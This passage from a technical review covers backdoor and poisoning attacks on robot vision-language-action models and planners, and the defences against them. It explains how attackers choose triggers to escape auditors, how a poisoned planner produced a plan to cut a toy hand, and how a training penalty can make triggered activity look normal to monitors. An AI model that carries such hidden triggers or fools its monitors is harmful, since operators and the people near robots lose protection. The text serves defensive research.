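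Their most useful result concerns accidental triggers, which the smolVLA experiment with one trigger word left unresolved. When they trained GPT-2 Large with ten triggers, mostly chosen at random, other unfamiliar words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, apparently because the model had learned to react to almost any odd word in that position. With ten triggers from the search, the figure was 2.5%. An auditor who tests a suspicious planner with random words might therefore detect a backdoor built with random triggers but miss one whose triggers came from a search.

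A backdoor word is also more convenient than text like Jones and colleagues', which an attacker often has to recompute for each instruction, but someone still has to get the word into the request. In a demonstration with a real arm, a toy knife and a toy hand, the researchers asked the robot to serve an apple and added the trigger. The resulting plan was to put the apple on the board, pick up the knife and cut the hand. They give no success rate for the real robot.

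### Checking the plan step by step

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge plans before the robot acts. Some harmful plans are hard to recognise because each step looks harmless. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table, do several other chores, and then serve coffee in it.

PROTEA first cuts the description of the room down to the objects the plan involves. The judge then receives one action at a time, with the current state of the room and the actions so far, and labels that action malicious or not. If the action is not labeled malicious, another call to a language model works out how it would change the room, so the cup's record now includes bleach. If the action is labeled malicious, the robot stops and makes a new plan.

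To test this, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless plans from the same household simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. The harmful steps came together at the beginning or end of the plan in the easy cases, while at least five harmless steps separated them in the hard ones. The researchers compared PROTEA with a simpler method that gives the judge the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

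| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 78.7% | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.4% | 53.2% | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 90.3% | 50.7% | – | – |

The dashes mark results plotted without totals. PROTEA substantially raised recall for those three models, even on the hard plans, but mainly added false alarms for the other three. With Grok-3-mini, 31% of flagged plans were harmless, up from 7%. Judges flagged plans in which the robot walked towards a rubbish bin or threw away clean towels.

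Altaweel and colleagues blame overthinking by models trained to reason step by step. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o-mini well, because it doesn't reason at length before it answers. Judging each action without the rest of the plan may be enough to make harmless actions look suspicious.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem in a home, where nearly every plan is harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that a checker catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones, and that one plan in 1,000 is harmful. Only about 2% of its alarms would be real. People who have to deal with so many false alarms are likely to turn the checker off.

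The Binghamton team didn't run PROTEA on plans from a MuTRAP planner. It would probably catch a plan that ends by cutting a hand, but a real attacker could choose a less obvious harm. The judges did worst on plans that disposed of keys, wallets or phones. PROTEA also depends on a trustworthy judge and an accurate description of the room. If the judge used the same poisoned soft prompt as the planner, or received a false list of objects, its approval would be unreliable. Most VLAs output movements without a written plan, so a checker like PROTEA can't be used on them.

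### When the right movement depends on the room

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that robots need context-aware layers of protection. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) illustrates their case with hot water, which is safe to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Barez, a co-author, notes that the tilt, flow rate and path can be identical in both cases. No limit on those quantities can then allow one and forbid the other.

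Robots once worked in places predictable enough for engineers to list the dangers in advance, and Robey told Penn Engineering that shutting a robot down at fixed limits was often enough. Those limits don't give the same protection when a robot accepts open-ended requests, because it can walk up to a crowd to do harm without exceeding a speed or force limit. In one of the team's trials, a robot dog refused plainly harmful commands but picked out crowds as places to put an explosive device when the request was framed as film dialogue.

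Fixed limits can also block the right action. *Open questions in physical AI safety* gives the example of chest compressions, which can be the correct treatment even if they break ribs. A force limit low enough to prevent that injury would stop a robot from giving compressions.

Robey and colleagues propose explicit written rules for the model, checks at several stages of the system, and training data with safety information. RoboGuard, from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), is one attempt at such a check. It writes safety rules based on the robot's surroundings, then produces a plan that obeys them.

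A rule about hot water near a hand only helps if the robot recognises the water, the heat and the hand. The checker therefore needs perception, which an attacker can mislead with some of the same patches, signs and false readings that work on the planner. Barez's fixed zones are harder for an attacker to get around, but they are crude. A zone that keeps an arm away from people's faces would stop the robot from hitting someone in the face, but also from feeding someone who can't feed themselves.

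*Open questions in physical AI safety* uses the term "action safety" for staying within physical limits and "decision safety" for choosing an action that is right in its context. The Binghamton researchers' second demonstration falls entirely under decision safety. Their robot arm followed a harmful plan hidden in a coffee-serving task and dropped a box of medicine into a rubbish bin. An arm can do that slowly, with a light grip and nowhere near a person, so a checker could detect the harm only if it had information about what was in the box and whether somebody still needed it.

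## Finding and removing hidden behaviour in a trained model

A company that downloads or buys a robot model can't easily detect a backdoor by measuring the model's success rate on normal tasks, because the backdoor hardly changes it. *FlipVLA* reports that its backdoors lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 by at most 1.5 percentage points in trials without the trigger, while the attack worked in 90% to 100% of triggered trials. Reliably telling a 95% success rate from 93.5% takes roughly 3,800 runs of each model, and the company would also need a clean copy for comparison. Even then, a small drop could have many causes other than a backdoor.

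More testing exposes the backdoor only if the trigger appears during a test. If one scene in 10,000 contains it, 1,000 test runs have about a 10% chance of including such a scene, and the tester might dismiss a single failure as an ordinary error.

Most of the defences below therefore monitor the model's internal activity while the robot works, so they can catch a fault that the attacker planted in training.

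### Why detectors for image classifiers struggle

STRIP, a 2019 detector for image classifiers, blends a suspicious picture with other pictures and checks how much the predicted label varies. Blending usually makes a normal picture's label unpredictable, but a picture containing the attacker's trigger tends to keep the attacker's label because the trigger affects the prediction more than the rest of the image does.

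A VLA has no single label to check, because the right action changes with every new image. GoBA, which makes a robot fetch the attacker's object, uses the same reaching, grasping and carrying as normal work, and BadVLA has no target action. When Chen and colleagues adapted two classifier defences, STRIP and activation clustering, to a VLA, both often mistook normal variation in the robot's movement for an attack.

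Alarm thresholds are hard to set for unfamiliar tasks, even when a detector's scores help distinguish triggered runs from normal ones. In the paper on the detector *TMT*, STRIP gave a GoBA-triggered run a more suspicious score than a normal run in 94% of random pairs. But with a threshold based on three familiar tasks, it detected only 4% of triggered runs on other tasks. When given normal runs from every task, it detected 80.4%.

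### Learning what normal activity looks like

TMT learns the suspect model's normal internal activity. A VLA represents each piece of an image or instruction as a list of numbers, called a token, and passes these tokens through many layers. The defender runs the model on inputs without triggers, records the tokens, and trains two small networks on the recordings, leaving the VLA's weights unchanged.

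One network, f, learns the usual pattern of the tokens X that enter the model's backbone. In training, the software mixes the tokens with random noise ε, and the network learns to predict the difference ε − X. At runtime the software adds no noise, and since the noise averages zero, the best prediction is −X. Whatever remains after adding X to the prediction measures how unfamiliar the input is:

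$$s_M = \frac{\left\|X + f(X;\, c)\right\|^2}{N d}$$

N is the number of tokens and d is the length of each. The context c is the average of the tokens from the model's previous query.

The other network learns how tokens normally change from one layer to the next. It predicts the difference H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ, scaled to the usual size of the change at that layer, where H_ℓ denotes the tokens at layer ℓ. A large error suggests that the model is processing the scene unusually. TMT checks one pair of adjacent layers and averages the largest per-token errors.

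TMT raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. The defender sets both thresholds using normal runs kept out of training. For s_M, the threshold is the level that 99% of those runs never exceed, plus a margin.

The developers trained TMT on three of LIBERO's ten longest tasks and tested it on others, using backdoored versions of OpenVLA-OFT. They also tested it on normal runs from all available tasks.

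| Attack | Triggered runs detected, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Triggered runs detected, familiar tasks | False alarms, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 1.60% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% | 95.4% | 0.60% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.25% |

The results on new tasks apply only after TMT has detected the backdoor once, because it selects the pair of layers to monitor after flagging a suspicious run on a familiar task. Until then, it relies on the input score, s_M, which alone detected 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs on new tasks. TMT would probably miss either trigger if an attacker first used it during an unfamiliar task.

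An alarm can also come too late. TMT usually detected GoBA as soon as the trigger appeared, but it needed an average of 5.68 queries to detect DropVLA. Each query produces a new action chunk, so the gripper may have already opened and dropped its object by then.

TMT detected 87.7% of GoBA runs on π0.5 in simulation, with no false alarms. On a real WidowX arm running π0.5, it caught every triggered run, again with no false alarms, but so did RND, a general novelty detector that used only the robot's physical state. In simulation, RND detected under 1% of GoBA runs on new tasks. The real tasks were evidently easier to monitor, so they provide little evidence that TMT's more complicated method is needed.

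### The cost of false alarms

If a robot performed 200 tasks a day, all new to the detector, TMT's false-alarm rates would mean about 1 false alarm a day for the model with the BadVLA backdoor (200 × 0.0057), 17 for the GoBA model (200 × 0.0857) and none for the DropVLA model. A buyer wouldn't know in advance which rate to expect. The DropVLA figure is also uncertain because the published percentages imply only about 250 normal runs. No false alarms in 250 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2%, or more than two a day.

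If each false alarm took five minutes to check, 17 a day would take staff almost an hour and a half. If an attacker used the trigger only once a month, staff would check around 500 false alarms for every real attack, and TMT would still miss one attack in six.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports this trade-off for a monitor that detects ordinary failures in π0.5. At one threshold, it flagged 80% of failing runs and 2.0% of successful ones. A lower threshold raised these rates to 96% and 6.1%. At 200 successful tasks a day, false alarms would rise from 4 to about 12. A false alarm does little harm if the robot can just back up and try again. A backdoor alarm is harder to handle, because the trigger may still be in view on the second attempt.

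### Covering the trigger

Stopping the robot at every alarm is the simplest response, but it leaves the task unfinished. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to find the trigger, remove it from the image and let the robot continue.

Their method first measures how uncertain the model is about each part of the image. It passes each image token through the layer that the language model uses to score words, then adds up the exponentials of those scores to get a total, E_i, which the researchers call evidence. For a vocabulary of V entries, the uncertainty of token i is

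$$U_i = \frac{V}{E_i + 2V}$$

Uncertainty varies between regions of a normal scene, but a trigger made it almost uniform in the backdoored models that Fu and colleagues studied. TrustVLA combines this uniformity with measures of how evidence builds up through the layers and how widely uncertainty varies in the first layer to produce a risk score, R. It bases the score's threshold, τ, on a small set of clean runs.

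When R exceeds τ, TrustVLA looks for regions that draw more attention in the model's later layers than in the model as a whole. A cup that the robot has to pick up may draw attention too, so the method tests each candidate by hiding it and recalculating the score. It accepts region S only if

$$R\left(M_S(x)\right) \le \tau$$

where M_S(x) is the image x with that region hidden. S can cover at most about 6% of the image. TrustVLA chooses a small region that greatly reduces the score, fills it in to match its surroundings, and gives the repaired image to the VLA. If no region passes the test, the robot should stop safely.

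On OpenVLA, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with BadVLA's trigger and all 2,000 runs with the trigger for INFUSE, the backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs of each model. With the trigger present, it increased average task success from zero to 90.2% for BadVLA and 93.7% for INFUSE. In a separate BadVLA experiment, the full method, which tests regions by hiding them, restored success in 88.4% of triggered runs, compared with 74.0% when it relied on attention alone.

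Fu and colleagues also tried TrustVLA on a real arm running π0.5, with a purple wooden block as BadVLA's trigger. With the trigger present, TrustVLA increased successful runs from 1 to 15 out of 30 at putting strawberries in a bowl, and from 1 to 24 out of 30 at stacking blocks. Without the trigger, the same model succeeded in 17 and 28 runs, so TrustVLA recovered most of the lost performance.

A buyer with few clean runs should expect more false alarms than in the main results. In a test on stored measurements, TrustVLA wrongly flagged 17.2% of normal samples with five clean samples to set the threshold, and 2.5% with 40.

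The method also did much worse on other attacks in the TMT paper's tests. On new tasks, it caught every BadVLA run but only 18% of GoBA runs, and it flagged 50.9% of the GoBA model's normal runs. It detected 0.4% of DropVLA runs. TMT is a competing method, so its developers had less reason to optimise this one, but a technical explanation is also plausible. Fu and colleagues chose their warning signs by studying BadVLA and INFUSE, which they tested as ways to make a robot fail. GoBA gives the robot a different goal, which it pursues competently, so it may not produce the same signs.

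### Rebuilding parts of the image

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Bera, a related method by some of the same researchers. Bera checks the individual tokens of each image without first testing whether the whole image is suspicious.

It starts by learning what image tokens look like in successful clean episodes. With μ for their average and Σ for their covariance (how their values usually vary together), the distance of a new token b_j from normal is

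$$s_j = (b_j - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (b_j - \mu)$$

Differences that are unusual in clean images add much more to s_j than common ones. A token is suspect only if s_j is high and the token belongs to the group that draws the most attention in the model's deeper layers. Li, Fu and colleagues found that the early layers respond similarly to clean and triggered images, but in later layers attention shifts from the task to the trigger.

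Bera then hides the suspect patches, and a decoder trained to fill in missing parts of images reconstructs them from the rest of the image. The VLA receives the reconstructed image and chooses its action as usual.

The researchers tested Bera on real robots, running 30 trials of each of four tasks, including grasping a can and shaking hands. A checkerboard covering 10% of the camera's view made backdoored versions of OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA perform the attacker's unsafe action in 90% to 97% of trials. Bera cut this to between 3% and 13%. Without the trigger, Bera reduced successes by at most one in 30 trials.

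Preventing the unsafe action doesn't always let the robot finish its task. With Bera, DexGraspVLA still performed the unsafe action in about 8% of triggered trials and completed the task in 74%, so in roughly 18% it did neither. With the best competing method, it completed the task in only 34%. Bera was also less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap than when it was a checkerboard or a circular block, apparently because the cap fitted the scene, and a careful attacker would choose a trigger that does.

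### Retraining without the backdoor

TMT, TrustVLA and Bera all leave the backdoor in the model's weights. Clean fine-tuning is an unreliable way to remove it, and cruder repairs have also worked poorly. When Fu and colleagues reset the 20% of modules that had changed most from a clean base model, the BadVLA backdoor kept 99.9% of its effect and the INFUSE backdoor kept 60.1%. Pruning suspicious parts of the network left one INFUSE model unable to complete any of 500 normal runs.

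TMT's developers had more success with purification, which retrains the model to ignore the trigger. They set up two copies of each simulated scene, identical except that only one contained the trigger. A frozen copy of the backdoored model, π, chose actions from the clean view, and the robot carried out those actions in both scenes. A second copy, π_ψ, then learned to produce the same actions from either view. With o for the clean view, õ for the triggered one and u for the instruction, training minimises

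$$L_P = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\right\|^2 + \left\|\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\right\|^2\right]$$

The part with o preserves normal behaviour, and the part with õ trains the model to act as though the trigger weren't there. This doesn't require a separate clean model, because the backdoored model behaves well when the trigger is absent.

| Attack | Success without trigger, before | Success without trigger, after | Success with trigger, before | Success with trigger, after |
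|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.5% |

The method requires examples of the trigger, so it can't help a buyer who only suspects that a model has a backdoor. A detector such as TrustVLA might supply them. If TrustVLA kept hiding the same mug, an engineer could build matching scenes with and without the mug. None of these papers tests the two steps together.

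Retraining against a known trigger may leave other ways to activate the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied this in image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They compared a model's internal features with and without the original trigger, then searched for small changes to a picture that would shift the features in the same direction. After one repair method, the original trigger worked only 7% to 10% of the time, but the changes they found worked 63% to 85% of the time. After another method, those changes worked 74% to 87% of the time.

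Some of those patterns might have fooled an unpoisoned classifier too, since the search is close to an ordinary adversarial attack. The main results don't include a comparison with an unpoisoned classifier, so it's unclear how much of the patterns' success depends on the old backdoor. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a purified VLA.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes another way a repair can fail. In language models, some methods stop the trigger from producing the attacker's chosen output but make it produce a different wrong one. TMT's purification results mostly rule out this failure for the triggers tested, because the robots completed their tasks with those triggers present.

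### What the defender needs

| Method | Trusted data | Access to the model | Triggers it is designed for | Tested against an attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT detection | Runs without the trigger | Read internal activity | Any that disturb internal activity | No |
| TrustVLA | A small set of clean runs from the robot's workplace | Read internal activity and attention, and edit images | Small visual ones | Yes, in a small test |
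| Bera | Successful clean episodes | Read image tokens and attention, and edit images | Small visual ones that stand out from the scene | No |
| TMT purification | Matching scenes with and without the trigger | Retrain the weights | Ones the defender has already found | No |

A customer who uses a model through a hosted service usually can't read its internal activity, so the provider would have to run these defences.

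Trusted data is also hard to obtain, because a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure that a recording is free of it. Bera uses successful episodes, which helps because a triggered run usually fails. TMT counts any run without the trigger as normal, even if the robot fails, which gives the buyer less evidence that a recording is clean.

An attacker who knows that a defender will monitor internal activity can try to make triggered activity look normal. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a response to circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts abnormal internal activity. It had reduced the success of their weight-editing attack from 94.5% to 45.2%, more than any other defence they tried. Fu and colleagues tested the idea against TrustVLA by adding a penalty to BadVLA's training:

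$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\left\|\psi(\tilde x)-\psi(x)\right\|^2$$

ψ stands for the measurements behind TrustVLA's risk score, x for a clean image and x̃ for the same image with the trigger. A larger λ puts more pressure on the model to make the two sets of measurements match. TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered runs at each of two values of λ, with no false alarms. But the test covered only one group of LIBERO tasks, and the penalty did nothing to stop TrustVLA from locating the trigger. Fu and colleagues don't claim that their method would withstand a determined attacker.

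Other detectors have proved easier to evade. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports that a new backdoor design cut the detection rate of Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector, from 96–98% to 1–18%.

An attacker must control the training procedure to add a penalty like the one in Fu and colleagues' test. An attacker who only uploads episodes would have to find demonstrations that happen to produce normal-looking activity. These monitors may therefore be harder to evade through poisoned data than through a tampered checkpoint, although no one seems to have compared the two directly.

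## Analysing poisoning and runtime attacks separately

An adversarial patch and a backdoor triggered by a red mug both act through the robot's camera. An analyst who treated both as camera attacks might train the model to ignore unfamiliar patterns, which could help against the patch but would probably leave the backdoor in the weights. To choose the right repair, the analyst has to know whether the attacker altered the training data or the runtime input, and the robot's behaviour may not reveal this.

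### The first boundary an attacker crosses

In their August 2026 survey, Liu, Guo and colleagues classify each attack by the first trust boundary it compromises. A trust boundary is a point where information passes into a part of the system with more power over the robot, such as where a camera image enters the model or an action chunk enters the controller. They record an attack as

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0,\, M,\, P,\, E \rangle$$

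B_0 is the first boundary the attacker compromises, M is the technique, P is the path the effect takes through the rest of the system, and E is the final effect. For the mug, B_0 is the model's training or supply chain, M is a backdoor, P runs from the camera image to the action chunk, and E is a failed task. For the patch, B_0 is the camera and M is an adversarial pattern, but P and E may be the same as for the mug.

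The survey lists twelve possible entry points. To assign an attack to one, an analyst works through twelve questions in a fixed order and stops at the first yes. The first question is whether the attacker wrote something malicious into the training, fine-tuning or distribution of a model. Later questions cover the user's instruction, stored context and memory, text and objects in the scene, raw sensor signals, and the remaining stages down to the motors. Because the training question comes first, every backdoor in a model's weights counts as a training or supply-chain attack, whether its trigger is a word, an object or a starting pose.

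A sign and a patch on the same wall can belong to different classes of attack. Defending against the sign requires rules about who may give orders, while defending against the patch requires more robust perception. The signs in *CHAI* have features of both, since their colours mattered as well as their wording, and Liu, Guo and colleagues list both boundaries for them.

The survey's coding doesn't always follow its rule. It lists VLALeaks only under training and supply chain. This attack tries to work out whether a given recording was in a VLA's training data, but it doesn't change that data, so the answer to the opening question should be no.

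### Other ways to classify attacks

Gong and colleagues use a similar rule with different boundaries. They assign a risk to the layer that introduces it, whatever its later consequences. BadVLA therefore belongs to their foundation-model layer, while a tampered package for the secure version of ROS 2 belongs to the surrounding ecosystem.

Li, Zheng and colleagues organise their survey by the robot's capabilities, so backdoors appear under perception, planning and action. This suits an engineer who is responsible for one component. It works less well for a VLA, because one network does all three jobs and the same poisoned model could belong under any of them.

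The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks by their timing in the AI system's life cycle, as well as by the type of system and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It lists data poisoning and model poisoning separately, a division similar to the one between data poisoning and checkpoint tampering.

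NIST's taxonomy is awkward to apply to robots because it lists attacks on predictive and generative AI separately. Evasion, the term for inputs that make a finished model err, appears only in the predictive list, and indirect prompt injection only in the generative one. A robot with a planner and a VLA can face both patches and misleading signs, so its analyst needs both lists. NIST's guidance is voluntary.

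Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act makes nearly the same division. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of the training data (data poisoning), manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning), and inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial examples or model evasion). Flipping bits in a finished checkpoint, as FlipVLA does, doesn't clearly match any of these descriptions. But the article also requires more generally that systems resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance.

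### When Article 15 applies

No robot maker has to comply with Article 15 yet. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a July 2026 amendment delayed the duties for those systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

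The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also changed how the Act applies to robots. Most of the Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery, which would normally include a robot arm. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives 2 August 2028 as the date from which they must apply. Article 15 would still apply directly to a robot sold as a medical device.

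The Machinery Regulation takes effect sooner, on 20 January 2027, according to the guide *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Manufacturers could therefore sell robots under it for about 18 months before the requirements from the AI Act take effect. EUROGIP notes that during that time they may rely on standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's relevant requirements.

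Some robot models may fall outside these rules. Under the European Union's amendment, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automation and convenience alone don't count. The maker of a laundry-folding VLA could argue that its model has no safety function, even though it moves an arm near people. That argument might fail because, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte, a system can still qualify if its malfunction endangers health or safety.

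### Access, reach and repair

| | Data poisoning | Checkpoint tampering | Runtime attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Permission or opportunity to add or alter training examples | Control of training, or the ability to change the weights | A way to reach the robot's sensors, instructions or commands |
| When the attacker acts | Before training | During training, or before the robot loads the weights | While the robot is working |
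| Robots reached | All that run a model trained on the data, if the effect survives | All that run the checkpoint or a model derived from it, if the effect survives | Usually one robot or site per attempt, but more through a shared service |
| How long it lasts | Until the developer replaces or repairs the weights | Until the developer replaces or repairs the weights | Usually until the false input stops, but longer if the robot stores it |
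| Traces left | Altered episodes and upload records, if the developer kept them | A hash mismatch if somebody changed a published file, but perhaps none if the publisher tampered with it | A patch or sign, camera recordings or network logs |
| Remedy | Remove the episodes and retrain from weights that predate them | Return to a trusted checkpoint | Remove the object or close the channel, then make the system more robust |
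| What a clean test result proves | The model works in the tested scenes without the trigger | The model works in the tested scenes without the trigger | The model works in the tested scenes without an attack |

Clean test results look similar for both kinds of attack, but runtime attacks are easier to test for. Anyone with the model's weights can compute an adversarial patch and measure how badly it disrupts the robot, though this may understate the danger because an attacker might find a better patch. The equivalent test for a backdoor requires knowing the trigger, which the tester usually doesn't. Monitors such as TMT don't need to know the trigger, but they can miss it.

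Backdoors such as INFUSE can survive ordinary fine-tuning, so fine-tuning isn't in the remedy row. Retraining from the poisoned checkpoint could fail in the same way, even after a developer has removed every bad episode.

The traces also last for different lengths of time. A poisoned episode may stay in a dataset for years, where an investigator who knows what to look for can find it. A visitor can take a patch away in a minute, leaving only what the robot recorded. A company that deletes camera footage each night would therefore lose most of the evidence of a runtime attack but keep all the evidence in its training data.

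### Two risks with the same average

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots on one checkpoint, which has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. Suppose also that an attacker plans to put a patch in front of one robot at each of 20 sites, and that each attempt has an independent 50% chance of working. These numbers are invented.

The expected number of affected robots is the same for both risks:

$$1000 \times 0.01 = 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 20 \times 0.5 = 10$$

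The possible outcomes are very different.

| Invented example | Shared checkpoint | Patches at 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Expected robots affected | 10 | 10 |
| Usual outcome | 0 (99% of the time) | 6 to 14 (about 96% of the time) |
| Worst outcome | 1,000 (1% of the time) | 20 (about once in a million) |
| Standard deviation | 99.5 | 2.2 |

The company would probably see the patches working and could learn from the early cases. It would most likely see nothing wrong with the checkpoint, just as it would if there had never been any risk, so years without an incident would be weak evidence that the next checkpoint was safe.

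Running two checkpoints on 500 robots each, instead of one on all 1,000, would change the spread of outcomes but not the average number of robots affected. If each checkpoint had an independent 1% chance of a backdoor, the chance of losing the whole fleet would fall from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that at least 500 robots were affected would nearly double, to 1.99%. Independence would be doubtful if both checkpoints came from the same pretrained model, because a backdoor in that model could reach all 1,000 robots.

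One objection is that a single patch can work on many robots. A UPA-RFAS patch worked on a model it wasn't computed for. If all 20 robots ran the same model, the attempts might no longer be independent. In the extreme case, the patch would work on all 20 robots half the time and on none the other half. The average would still be 10, but the standard deviation would rise from 2.2 to 10.

Even then, the patch can't affect a robot that never sees it. To reach all 1,000 robots, an attacker would have to deliver it 1,000 times, and each delivery would take some effort and carry some chance that somebody notices. A backdoored checkpoint would reach all of them through the company's own software update.

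This reply is weaker when a single attack reaches many robots. An attacker might get a pattern printed on packaging that passes through every warehouse, or break into the hosted service that sends action chunks to the whole fleet. These would still be runtime attacks, because the weights don't change, but they could affect about as many robots as a bad checkpoint would. An analyst should therefore estimate how many robots each attack would reach.

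### Backdoors need a trigger too

The example counts a robot as affected if it carries the backdoor, but it misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, divide the life of a backdoor into five phases:

- Implantation, when the attacker puts poisoned examples into the training data.
- Dormancy, when the backdoor survives training and normal tests.
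- Activation, when the trigger appears in front of a working robot.
- Expression, when the model makes a false prediction or takes a wrong action.
- Reinforcement, when the system stores the result as ordinary experience.

Different people can implant and activate a backdoor. Somebody who uploads poisoned episodes might never go near the robot, and an accomplice could bring the trigger without understanding how it works. If the trigger is a common mug, a staff member might activate the backdoor by accident.

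Keeping mugs away from the robot would stop that backdoor from activating, but anyone who brought one back could activate it. Replacing the weights would remove the vulnerability at every site. The site manager can remove the mugs immediately, but may have to wait for the developer to replace the weights.

Replacing a poisoned model's weights wouldn't prevent every failure, because an unpoisoned model may also fail when the trigger object is in view, as OpenVLA sometimes did in the *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* tests.

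### Recordings that become training data

A runtime attack can turn into data poisoning if the developer trains on what deployed robots record. Let R_k be the recordings from robots running the weights θ_k, and let F be the filter that decides which of them to keep. Then

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup F(R_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Train}(D_{k+1};\, \theta_k)$$

Suppose an attacker hangs a sign in one warehouse, the robot there follows it, and the filter keeps the recording as training data. The next model may learn to behave that way even when there is no sign, and the developer then sends that model to every warehouse. Taking the sign down would protect the robot that saw it, but it wouldn't remove the learned behaviour from the new model's weights.

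The first-boundary rule is ambiguous here. The attacker acted directly on the scene, which makes this a runtime attack. But the survey's opening question is whether malicious influence reached the training data, and it did. Liu, Guo and colleagues tell analysts to look for the direct point of attack, which favours calling it a runtime attack. In practice, two linked entries would be better, one for the robot that followed the sign and one for the model trained on the recording, because the two cases have different victims and remedies.

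A success filter would reject many attacked recordings, since most patches make the robot fail. *RoboLineage* describes a system that admits only accepted runs to its main training set and keeps useful failures in a separate pool. An attacker would be more likely to get past the filter with successful runs that contain something extra, such as a particular object beside every cup the robot picks up.

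Attackers can also poison training data through human corrections. Many developers let an operator take over when a robot struggles, then train the robot on the operator's movements. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious correction could teach a robot that a blocked action is safe or that it may enter a restricted area. They advise developers to keep execution logs, human corrections, simulated runs and trusted validation recordings separate until someone has checked them.

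A backdoor can also generate new poisoned training data. Each time the trigger appears, the robot may record it together with the attacker's action. If those recordings pass the filter, they will enter the next round of training. A developer who had found and deleted the original poisoned episodes could then reintroduce the backdoor by training on the robot's own recordings.

To prevent this, the developer needs to know which model was running when the robot made each recording. RoboLineage stores this information when an earlier model helped to collect the data. After discovering a bad checkpoint, the developer could find and remove the models descended from it and the recordings it produced.

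There is little evidence on how often these attacks would work. Liu, Chen and colleagues found no reusable benchmark for poisoning through feedback, only demonstrations in separate papers with their own set-ups, so the results are hard to compare.

### Memory and examples in the prompt

Some robot planners store notes about past tasks and read them later. Others receive a few worked examples in the prompt each time they plan. An attacker who alters these notes or examples changes the context C but not the weights θ. This is a runtime attack by the table's definition, but it can last much longer than a patch.

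Liu, Guo and colleagues describe an attack that poisons a few worked examples so that a language model writes faulty robot programs when a particular word or visual condition appears. It works like a backdoor, although nobody retrains the model. Someone could also plant the examples months before the robot goes into service, so the date of the attack doesn't determine whether it is poisoning or a runtime attack. It is better to classify the attack by what the attacker altered, because that determines the remedy. In this case the operator has to replace the examples, and retraining the model would not help.

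Poisoned memory can be harder to clear. The planner may retrieve a false note whenever a similar task comes up, then write a new note based on the result. Automatic summaries can merge the false claim with genuine ones. Deleting the original entry would leave these new notes and summaries in place, so the operator needs either a record of which notes came from which or an earlier backup of the whole memory. Liu, Guo and colleagues also suggest checking entries before the robot stores them, labelling their source and letting them expire.

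If a fleet shares one memory, a single false entry could affect as many robots as a bad checkpoint, because it could reach every robot that reads it. But an operator who found the entry in time could delete it without waiting for a new model.

This problem mainly concerns planners, since a VLA such as π0.7 stores only a few seconds of images.

### Separate first, then linked

Analysing each stage separately helps assign defensive work to the people who can do it. The people who select training data can check contributors and episodes, but they can't watch every warehouse for strange signs. A site manager can remove such a sign but has no way to inspect the pretraining data. Neither would know what to do from a single score for "visual attacks" that covered both stages.

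The stages then have to come back together, because a backdoor causes harm only if several things happen in turn. With N robots sharing a checkpoint, the expected number that misbehave is

$$N \times P(\text{backdoor}) \times P(\text{trigger appears}) \times P(\text{trigger works})$$

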